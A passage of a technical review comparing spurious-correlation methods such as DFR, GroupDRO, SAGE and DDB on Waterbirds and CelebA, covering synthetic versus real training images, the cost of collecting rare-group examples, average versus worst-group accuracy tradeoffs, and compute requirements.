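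This is close to what a perfect background editor could achieve. The birds are unaltered, the backgrounds come from the same collection as those in the test set, and the images contain no generator artifacts. Yet DFR scores a point higher using the original training images. Waterbirds therefore can't show much benefit from a better generator, because there is little left to gain over reweighting.

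Comparison with the control also shows that using synthetic images lowers accuracy. Basu and colleagues' group-balanced mixture of real and generated images reached 79.1%, 13 points below the composites. The two experiments used different training settings and numbers of images, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

Photographs of a rare subgroup can be retrieved instead of generated. Geng and colleagues found that training CLIP on real images retrieved from Stable Diffusion's training data improved its recognition of aircraft much more than training on the same number of synthetic images. A retrieved set of photographs of blond men or of ducks in forests would be the natural baseline for Clustered DreamBooth, because both would draw on the same web collection.

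Collecting rare images from scratch means looking through many common ones. CelebA's validation set has only 182 blond men among 19,867 faces. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land only because its designers balanced the backgrounds. At the training set's rate of 1.2%, finding that many would require searching about 11,400 images. DFR relies on "a small balanced set", a description that can obscure how many images must be searched to build one. That number grows as the group gets rarer.

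### Average accuracy and compute

Improving a classifier's accuracy on its worst group usually lowers its overall accuracy somewhat. CelebA is the best dataset for measuring this tradeoff because its test set has nearly the same mix of groups as its training set, so different ways of averaging give similar results.

| Method | Average accuracy, ERM → method | Change | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
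| GroupDRO | 95.3% → 92.9% | −2.4 | 88.9% |
| DFR | 95.3% → 91.3% | −4.0 | 88.3% |
| SAGE | 95.5% → 90.1% | −5.4 | 85.7% |
| DDB | 96.0% → 87.3% | −8.7 | 85.8% |

GroupDRO and DFR do better than SAGE on both average and worst-group accuracy. SAGE's 5.4-point loss in average accuracy amounts to about 1,080 more errors on the 19,962 test images, and its 41-point gain on the worst group amounts to about 74 more blond men classified correctly. That trade might be worthwhile for a hospital that would accept many false alarms to avoid missing a disease in one group of patients, but it might not be for sorting photos.

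On Waterbirds, the trade-off seems to depend on how average accuracy is weighted. Average accuracy rises from 90.8% to 93.5% with SAGE and from 90.2% to 93.6% with DDB, but these look like plain averages over the test images, which give the minority groups heavy weight. When groups are weighted by their share of the training set, DFR lowers average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. The weighted average would be the better guide if most birds in use appeared on their usual backgrounds.

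Basu and colleagues describe the averages in their comparison as averages of the group accuracies, but the 94.9% they list for ERM on CelebA must have been calculated differently. ERM's accuracy on one of the four groups is 47.8%, so the average of the four could be at most 87.0%.

DFR also needs by far the least compute of these methods. It computes the features only once, and Kirichenko and colleagues could run it on the 1.2 million images of Stylized ImageNet within minutes on one GPU. GroupDRO requires training the whole network, usually several times to find good settings.

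Fine-tuning SAGE's generator and making the training images took about 17 GPU-hours for Waterbirds, 152 for CelebA and 8.5 for MetaShift, all on consumer graphics cards. This is a modest amount of computing for a single dataset, and probably cheaper than hiring people to find and label rare photographs. But the amount grows quickly for methods that edit every image. Cross-variant learning requires about 19,000 new images for Waterbirds and would require about 650,000 for CelebA.
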